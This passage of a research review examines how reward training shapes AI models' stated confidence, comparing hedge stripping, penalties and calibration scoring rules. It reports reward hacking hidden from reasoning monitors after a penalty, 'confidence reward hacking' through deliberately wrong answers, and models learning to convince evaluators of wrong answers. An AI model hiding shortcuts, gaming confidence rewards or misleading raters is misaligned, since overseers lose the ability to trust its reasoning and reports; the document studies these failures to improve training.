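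Neither study refutes the other, because they differ in too many ways. The later one used newer judges, scores instead of verdicts, and images, for which "appears to be" is a normal way to describe something unclear. "I'm not sure" admits uncertainty much more bluntly. A judge could easily reward the mild phrase and penalize the blunt one, and then a single correction for "hedging" would be wrong for at least one of them.

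An adjustment with the wrong sign makes the judge's bias worse. Suppose a developer reads the 2024 results and adds 0.2 to the reward for each hedged answer, but the current judge already favors hedges by 0.2. Hedged answers then have a total advantage of 0.4. With β = 0.1, a model that hedged in 10% of its answers would hedge in about 86% of them, and users would learn almost nothing from its hedges.

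### Choosing the correction for each dataset

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures which attributes affect the rewards on each new set of answers and corrects for those alone, editing only the weights of the reward head. It first learns directions for attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). For each attribute, it prepares the strongest edit that doesn't lower accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a set amount. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how closely the rewards follow them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top-ranked edits.

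Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks of superficial bias. Policies that Liu and colleagues trained with an edited reward model became less wordy and less sycophantic, while the quality of their answers stayed about the same. Because these gains come from several attributes together, they don't measure how well the confidence edit works alone or how it affects honest hedges.

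The method reduces the reward's dependence on confidence instead of adding a fixed number of points, so it does not give hedges a bonus when the reward already favors them. But it chooses its edits without knowing which answers are right. If confident answers in a new dataset are better, rewards will rightly rise with confidence, and the method may still select confidence for removal. The limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but it applies only to the original data.

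### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A penalty on wording can also hide the behavior that the wording describes. Google published an example in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's safety work on a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

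The example concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

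If the signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have seen fewer of them, even though the total had grown.

The comparison with confident wording holds best for hedges. Mentioning a shortcut and writing "I'm not sure" both admit that something may be wrong with the answer. When training penalizes such an admission, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving it out, which is easier than fixing the fault. Raters who mark down hedged answers therefore apply the same kind of pressure as Google's accidental penalty. Penalizing an agent for saying it had not run the tests would do the same.

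The comparison is weaker for strengtheners. A developer loses a warning when a model stops mentioning its shortcuts, but loses nothing when it stops writing "I'm certain" on wrong answers. Shortcuts also earn reward, so training encourages the model to keep taking them without mentioning them, whereas a wrong answer usually earns less than a right one. As with shortcuts, though, removing the phrase doesn't necessarily change the belief behind it, and a model penalized for "I'm certain" may keep giving the same wrong answer as a plain statement.

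Google also did a comparable run in which whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout, much as the formula for stripping predicts for wording that is neither rewarded nor penalized.

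## Scoring stated confidence separately from the answer

Stripping claims of confidence hides a model's warnings from the rater, and a penalty has to match a bias whose size the developer rarely knows. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the model's statement of confidence and grading it separately. The developer has a rater or reward model grade the bare answer, or checks it against an answer key. A formula then compares the stated confidence with that grade and adds or subtracts reward depending on how accurate the stated confidence was.

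### Identical answers with different confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed an early method of this kind after testing how stated confidence scores affect reward models. They used RewardBench, a test set that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, along with an instruction explaining the scale. They drew the scores at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so the scores carried no information about the answers.

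When the same answer appeared once with a high score and once with a low one, the reward models consistently favored the version with the high score, whether the answer was the preferred or the rejected one. When the preferred answer had the low score and the rejected answer had the high one, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than they did without scores.

Favoring high confidence on a good answer is reasonable, since a right answer with "Confidence: 1" misleads the reader. The problem is favoring it on bad answers too. The test compares only high confidence scores with low ones, so it can't show whether stated certainty raises the rating or stated doubt lowers it.

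Leng and colleagues tested two models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, before and after feedback training. The models' stated confidence varied widely before this training and was nearly always at the top of the scale afterward.

### PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, both named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common optimizer for the last step of training.

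PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of every preferred and every rejected answer, then fine-tuned an existing reward model R to minimize

−log σ[R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)] − log σ[R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)]

where σ converts a difference in reward into a Bradley–Terry probability. The reward model learns to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

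PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the reward is calculated:

1. The policy gives an answer and a confidence score, which a program rescales to a number s between 0 and 1.
2. The program deletes the score, and the reward model rates the bare answer. Call this rating r̂.
3. The program keeps a running average Δ of past ratings. After each batch, the new Δ is 10% of the batch's average plus 90% of the old Δ.
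4. The policy receives r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5), where w sets the strength of the adjustment.

With w = 2, the value in the experiments, and a running average of 1, the policy receives:

| Rating of the bare answer | High confidence (s = 0.9) | Low confidence (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| r̂ = 2, better than average | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| r̂ = 0, worse than average | −0.8 | 0.6 |

High confidence therefore pays on good answers and costs reward on bad ones.

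The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 20,000 prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, and tested them on six datasets. These are the results for Llama on CommonsenseQA, when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
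| PPO with confidence prompts, reward model uncorrected | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, so at 0.5 the confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The third row is close to 0.5. In that run, the biased reward model scored the confidence along with the answer, and the stated confidence became nearly useless, as one would expect when right and wrong answers get the same bonus.

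PPO-C greatly reduced the calibration error but left AUROC the same as under ordinary PPO. The model apparently learned to state lower confidence in general rather than to recognize its mistakes. The lower confidence did not carry over to every task. On school mathematics problems, again without written reasoning, Llama was right about 10% of the time, and its calibration error was still 0.80 after PPO-C, which implies an average stated confidence of around 90%.

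General quality hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M comparisons to direct preference optimization, which lowered calibration error without reducing accuracy.

### Why PPO-C favors extreme reports

With w = 2, the formula for PPO-C can be rearranged as

r = 2s × r̂ + (1 − 2s) × Δ

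The expected reward is linear in the stated confidence s. If the model's expected rating is above the running average, raising s always raises the expected reward, so the best report is 1. If it is below the average, the best report is 0. A middle value is optimal only when the expected rating equals the average, in which case every report gives the same expected reward.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving an answer rated 2 and a 40% chance of giving one rated 0, with Δ = 1. It earns an average of 1.24 if it reports a confidence of 0.6, but 1.40 if it claims certainty.

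The formula also gives the model no incentive to improve answers that it predicts will be below average, because at s = 0, the bottom of the scale, the model receives Δ regardless of the answer's quality.

PPO-C also treats the reward model's score as ground truth. If the reward model overrates a fluent false answer, the policy gets extra reward for expressing confidence in it. As with any separate confidence field, a phrase like "I'm certain" in the answer can still raise r̂.

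The comparison with a running average adds another error. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores can be compared only between answers to the same prompt, because training uses only the difference between two such answers' scores. Suppose a reward model scores poems around 3 and proofs around 0, and the running average is 1.5. PPO-C would then teach the policy to be confident about poems and doubtful about proofs, whatever their quality.

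### A rule that rewards the true probability

A proper scoring rule fixes the pull toward extremes. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

z − (c − z)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

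In the last form, any gap between c and p lowers the expected reward by the square of the gap, so the best report is c = p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model still has an incentive to be accurate. A model that raises its chance of being right from 60% to 90%, and reports it honestly, raises its expected reward from 0.36 to 0.81.

For the model with a 60% chance of a good answer, the two rules reward different reports:

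| Stated confidence | Average reward under PPO-C | Average reward under z − (c − z)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 |

The same reward follows from the idea of behavioral calibration in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging over all possible targets. In betting terms, the model faces a bet at every target t from 0 to 1 and takes each one where t is below its stated confidence c. A right answer wins 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t, and declining scores 0, so a bet is worth taking only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. Adding up the bets from 0 to c gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong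 one, which is the reward above. The rule therefore penalizes confident mistakes at every threshold, and the developer doesn't have to choose one.

### When a wrong answer pays

The formula needs the z term. If the reward were only −(c − z)², an honest model would average −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at p = 0.6. It could instead score 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

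*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. Adding z prevents it only if accuracy carries enough weight. If the squared error counts double, an honest model earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer again scores higher on hard questions.

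The logarithmic score, another well-known proper scoring rule, has the same weakness at any weight. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c), where c is the model's stated confidence. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages about −0.23 if it tries to answer correctly and states its confidence honestly, but close to 0 if it answers wrongly on purpose with almost no confidence. Here, answering wrongly on purpose scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

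Tan and colleagues give a general test. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honesty and accuracy are both best, at least weakly, if and only if

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

at every confidence level and a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near zero. For the Brier version both ratios equal −2, so it passes. In their experiments, models learned to hack some of the reward schemes that fail the test, while schemes that pass it were resistant.

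### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which trains models to reason using a combined reward for correctness and calibration. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The usual reward depends only on correctness, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

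The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. In a separate run, they trained it on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
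|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Unlike PPO-C, RLCR improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and accuracy barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose only to 0.09.

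The benefit shrank on unfamiliar questions. Across six datasets that the HotpotQA model had not trained on, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness-only training and 0.40 for the original model. An error of 0.21 is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%.

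### Training the answer and the confidence apart

RLCR gives the whole response a single reward, so a poor score for confidence also counts against the reasoning that led to a right answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) argue that this hurts accuracy. They prove that when a model is overconfident but still more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, the change that most improves its accuracy partly works against the change that most improves its calibration.

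Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) has the model write its confidence after a marker. The correctness reward affects only the words before the marker, and the confidence reward affects only the number after it. OpenAI's confessions use the same kind of separation. Separating the rewards also removes the incentive to make deliberate mistakes, because the answer gets no reward for failing predictably. The separation isn't complete, because the answer and the stated confidence still share the same weights.

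DCPO sets its confidence target using several attempts at the same question. If the model solves a question in six of ten attempts, its accuracy on that question is 0.6. The target for each attempt combines this accuracy with whether that attempt was right, and the confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the target.

Tan and colleagues note that this is not a proper scoring rule. With an equal mix, the target in the example is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones will minimize the average distance by reporting 0.8, the more common target. Under squared distance, it would report 0.6, its actual chance of being right.

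Whether the separation helps in practice is uncertain. Two research teams reran both methods in September 2026, in the papers discussed below. All of these results come from Qwen3-8B, and each cell gives accuracy followed by calibration error:

| Experiment | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2%, 0.32 | 65.3%, 0.14 | 64.7%, 0.12 |
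| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 72.2%, 0.22 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 58.1%, 0.18 | 55.3%, 0.08 | 57.6%, 0.15 |

RLCR lowered calibration error in every comparison, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of nearly three. DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in three of the four comparisons. DCPO's calibration was slightly better than RLCR's in two comparisons and clearly worse in the other two, and in one it was no better than training on correctness alone. A developer who cares most about calibration therefore has no strong reason to prefer DCPO.

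### A few favorite numbers

The scoring rule gives a model its best expected score when it states the true probability that its answer is correct, but the model still has to find that probability. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

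The cluster persisted through RLCR. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly switched between the same few confidence values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how reinforcement learning works. A model learns only from the reports it makes, and they prove that the push toward or away from any value is limited by how often the model already reports it. A value the model almost never reports therefore gets almost no push, even if it is the right one.

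A penalty for drifting from the reference model would make overconfidence harder to train away. Suppose that on questions where the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the reference model reports 95% confidence 95 times as often as 60%. Reporting 60% gives an expected reward 0.1225 higher. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of the honest report by only 3.4, so even at the optimum the model reports 95% about 28 times as often as 60%. With β = 0.02, it reports 60% rather than 95% about 83% of the time. Damani and colleagues trained without this penalty.

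As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each response's stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 or 0). They then choose training examples evenly across the confidence scale, so that the model learns to report low and middling values. Starting RLCR from this model reduced its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general reasoning, without lowering accuracy.

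*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to having models write their confidence as text. The model picks a number at random from those it considers plausible, which adds error. If it reports 50% half the time and 90% the other half, when the answer has a 70% chance of being right, its average squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always reported 70%. In practice, models avoid this added error by using only a few numbers, so right and wrong answers end up with the same ones.

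Part of the discarded information can be recovered. For the model trained only on correctness, the researchers replaced the confidence number it wrote with an average over its candidate digits. This raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 without further training.

Their own method, CREDO, skips the written number. It reserves two special tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and computes

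c = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

from the probabilities that the model gives them. Because c varies smoothly with the model's weights, training can reduce the squared error directly, without waiting for the model to try the right number by chance. On programming problems, the method offered 932 different confidence cutoffs for deciding which answers to trust, compared with 10 for DCPO. When Fan and colleagues moved models trained on programming to mathematics, CREDO's calibration error was 0.12 and RLCR's was 0.17.

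Scoring stated confidence separately gives software a good confidence number, but it doesn't teach the model to write "I'm not sure". The developer would have to show users the number or turn it into words.

### From numbers to ordinary language

A scoring rule can grade phrases if each one is assigned a number. Suppose the developer counts "I'm not sure" as 0.3, "I think" as 0.6 and a plain statement as 0.95. The loss (c − p)², where c is the phrase's value and p is the probability that the answer is correct, is smallest for the value closest to p. The best policy therefore switches phrases at the midpoints between values, using "I'm not sure" when p is below 45%, "I think" from 45% to 77.5%, and a plain statement above that.

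Plain statements need a value too, or the model could avoid a bad score by leaving out the confidence phrase. The values should match how readers understand the phrases, which varies between people and languages.

Wang and colleagues tried a simple version in which the model labeled its confidence low, medium or high. After RLCR, its calibration error in mathematics was 0.18 and its AUROC 0.74, compared with 0.14 and 0.82 for two-decimal probabilities. On general reasoning, the labels had the lower calibration error, 0.24 against 0.33, but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Training can therefore work with coarse words, though they give less detail. The experiment used only fixed labels, so it didn't test hedges within sentences.

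Studies of free hedging suggest that models start with only a loose link between phrase and probability. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers with each phrase were right, using seven models and seven datasets. They used a phrase's accuracy in one part of a dataset (say, 80% for "fairly certain") to predict its accuracy elsewhere. The predictions were off by an average of 8 percentage points within the same dataset and 18 points from one dataset to another.

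The order of a model's phrases also varied across datasets, with an average correlation between rankings of only 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order. A user who learned from trivia questions that a model's "probably" was safer than its "likely" could not count on this for legal questions.

Accuracy may be an unfair standard for judging hedges, since a model's internal confidence can be high even when its answer is false. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore compared hedges with a model's internal confidence. They asked the model each question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the original sentence. They then averaged these figures over all sentences containing a given phrase and took the result as the confidence the phrase stands for, regardless of how a human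 reader would interpret it.

The results were similar across 13 models and 11 datasets. A phrase's meaning was fairly consistent within a task, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16, but less consistent across tasks, with errors of 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 within a task to 0.26 across tasks.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently, with correlations of 0.68 or more. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, much closer to the earlier study's result. These models most reliably express whether they are hedging at all, and finer differences between hedges mean little.

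Instructions alone did not fix this. Telling four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty made the phrases even harder to tell apart. None of these studies trained models with a scoring rule for phrases, so they don't show how much such training could achieve. Still, the results suggest that a developer should begin with two or three clearly different phrases and check that each keeps its value across several kinds of task.

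### Questions without an answer key

RLCR, DCPO and CREDO all require a way to tell whether an answer is right. Many requests, such as those for medical advice or criticism of an essay, have no answer key, and developers depend most on human ratings for these.

If a rater or a model judge decides which answers count as correct, the scoring rule trains the model to predict that verdict instead of the truth. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. The stated confidence that scores best is then the chance of acceptance, 0.54 + 0.12 = 66%. If more persuasive prose makes the judge accept 60% of wrong answers, that confidence rises to 78% and the expected reward rises from 0.44 to 0.61, with no gain in accuracy. The model again has an incentive to influence the evaluator, and its stated confidence now reflects the evaluator's mistakes.

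The distortion could be severe with human raters, because the crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues overlooked most factual errors in assertive answers. A model scored on their labels would get the best score by reporting about 98% confidence in these answers, though only about 75% of them were free of factual errors.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes model judges as badly overconfident, sensitive to the order of the options and open to being fooled by a single token. It proposes calibrating the judge, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. A developer could then replace z with the judge's score. If those scores are right on average for the answers in question, the model again scores best by reporting its true chance of being right. But keeping the judge calibrated as the policy changes is difficult, because training favors the answers that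 the judge overrates.

A single confidence score is too coarse for a long answer. Tan and colleagues mention a method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and rewards it using a logarithmic scoring rule. This requires a person or an automated grader to judge every sentence.

A developer can also train confidence on questions that have an answer key and rely on the calibration carrying over to questions that don't. The evidence for this is moderately encouraging, since RLCR roughly halved calibration error on datasets it was not trained on. But those datasets also had answer keys, and most of their answers were short. These experiments did not test whether a model trained to state its confidence on trivia would also express its uncertainty accurately in a page of medical advice.

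## Whether the pressure moves to other features

The formula for stripped text supports only half of the fourth premise, because it covers only the wording that raters no longer see. Raters still score the stripped copy, and its length, layout and evidence can also impress them.

Lamparth and colleagues describe bias substitution as the pressure moving to features correlated with the corrected one. They have in mind "spurious" features, which add no information about an answer's quality for someone who already knows the question and the answer's other features.

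### How removing one reward changes another feature

Stripping hedges before rating can affect how common another feature is, even if raters don't reward that feature. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models write longer answers when they are unsure, because they hedge and qualify. Suppose a reference model hedges 20% of its answers, and 50% of its hedged answers are long, compared with 20% of the others. Raters don't care about length but subtract 0.2 for a hedge. With β = 0.1, ordinary training cuts hedged answers to about 3%, and 21% of all answers are long. If the developer strips hedges before rating, 26% of answers are long, only because the model still hedges 20% of the time.

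Whether the pressure moves also depends on how the developer sets β. Suppose two spurious features vary independently in the reference model's answers, each with a standard deviation of one, and raters add the same reward *a* per unit of each. At the optimum, each feature rises by a/β on average and adds (a/β)²/2 to the KL divergence, for a total of (a/β)². If stripping removes the reward for one feature and β stays the same, the other still rises by a/β. If the developer instead trains until the divergence reaches the same total as before, the remaining feature can rise by √2 × a/β, or 41% more.

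Raters may also change what they look for. If they can't see "I'm not sure", they have to judge accuracy in another way, and they could easily go by the length of the explanation, since Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises people's confidence in an answer. The reward for length would then grow, which a formula with fixed rewards doesn't capture.

### From shorter answers to overconfidence

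Lamparth and colleagues caused one feature to replace another in a full training run. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained each version four times, with different random seeds, for 600 steps. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and open trivia questions. For each trivia question, the model gave an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer was right.

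| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model less accurate on open questions and more overconfident. Training without a penalty had neither side effect, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success. The model did not become significantly more or less likely to abandon an answer when a user objected.

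The penalty increased overconfidence mostly by making the model less accurate. Average stated confidence exceeded trivia accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one. Of the 19 added points, 15 came from extra wrong answers and 4 from higher stated confidence. Those 4 points are therefore most of the evidence that the pressure moved to stated confidence, rather than the penalty simply damaging the model.

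Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedges because they take up space, and that reward models already favor confident answers. They did not count hedges or test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence. Their experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. In an earlier experiment they cite, over-cautious refusals were the fault that remained after a length penalty. That experiment did not compare the refusals with an unpenalized model's, but it suggests that the direction of a shift is hard to predict.

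The experiment moved pressure from length to confidence. Stripping might move it from confidence to length or another feature, but that is an inference that needs its own test. The pressure could well be weaker, because a length penalty lowers the score of every answer, while stripping only removes a reward. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that reads stripped text would help test whether stated confidence rose because confident wording was rewarded. If it still rose, that reward could not have been the cause.

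### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing two trained policies, one with the correction and one without it. They ask whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed:

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
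| Same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They put the length experiment in the bottom right cell. They warn that corrections estimated from data can belong in different cells depending on whether the ratings came from humans or a model judge.

Applying the table to stripping requires deciding whether hedges count as part of an answer's quality. If quality means accuracy alone, a rise in hedging is a change in a spurious feature. But the same rise can be an improvement for users who rely on honest hedges to decide what to check.

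### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle it

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, since this takes much less compute than training a new policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot, in general, distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

Their proof uses three features: the targeted one, another spurious one and true quality. The reward model adds them up with equal weight, and the correction drops the targeted one. In the fixed set, the three features are uncorrelated. In the reference model's answers they follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and a policy trained on a reward with weights *c* then has average features Σc/β. Dropping the targeted feature therefore changes the average of each other feature by

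−(its covariance with the targeted feature)/β

Four reference models, each with features of variance one, give four different outcomes:

| Targeted feature's correlation with the other spurious feature | Its correlation with quality | Change in the other spurious feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
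| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The fixed set, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any score computed from the fixed set is the same too. In the bias substitution row, the other spurious feature decreases. The definition counts a change in either direction, so bias substitution doesn't always mean that the model has found a new way to impress raters.

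The phrase "I'm certain" can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose 60% of the answers a reference model might give to a question are right. Raters add 0.5 for the phrase and otherwise can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and β = 0.1. The effect of stripping on accuracy then depends on where the reference model uses the phrase:

| Right answers with the phrase | Wrong answers with the phrase | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training with stripping |
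|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 85% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 29% | 60% |

Raters' preference for certainty happens to favor right answers in the first row, so stripping loses that advantage, but in the last row it favors wrong answers, and stripping prevents that harm. The effect depends on how the phrase is distributed among answers to the same question, because training compares those answers with each other. A model that says "I'm certain" mainly on easy questions would gain much less accuracy from the raters' preference than the first row suggests.

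The proof requires a fixed set of answers that differs from what the reference model writes. If the set consists of the reference model's own answers and β is known, a tester can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favors answers that the reference model almost never gives.

Lamparth and colleagues also found the problem in a published correction for length. They had a small model write 64 answers to each prompt and had each of five reward models pick the best one. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, the correction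 lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Comparing the two trained policies does settle which class an outcome belongs to, provided the tester measures true quality and every relevant spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the difficulty lies in obtaining the measurements. In a survey of 30 published works on reducing reward biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to establish success:

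| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other features were not measured well enough | 12 |
| Effect on quality not measured or not separated from other changes | 13 |

For two of the five remedies, the evidence of a fall comes from the survey's own reruns. Some of the survey's authors had developed one of these two methods, which removes a direction from the reward model and was applied here to length. None of the 30 works measured how much confidence the resulting policy expressed. The published results for the other 25 remedies are compatible with failure, but the survey doesn't show that those remedies failed.

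### What made wrong answers convincing

An older experiment gives some idea of what persuades raters apart from confident wording. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

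The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | False approvals before | False approvals after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

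These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs. The training setup cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The model could hardly learn to be right, so persuasion was its main way to earn more reward. With the bugs fixed and a newer Llama model, training greatly improved accuracy, and the reviewers found no evidence that the model had learned to mislead. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model. In a forum post about the review, they say they do not question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

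The review suggests that substitution is most likely where a model cannot raise its reward by becoming more accurate. It doesn't change the fact that evaluators approved these particular wrong answers, so what convinced them is still informative. Wen and colleagues studied the evaluators' written feedback and identified several causes, few of which stripping would affect:

| What made the wrong answer convincing | What stripping would do |
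|---|---|
| Invented evidence, or real passages picked to fit the answer | Leave it in, because it is part of the argument |
| An argument that stayed on one side throughout | Nothing |
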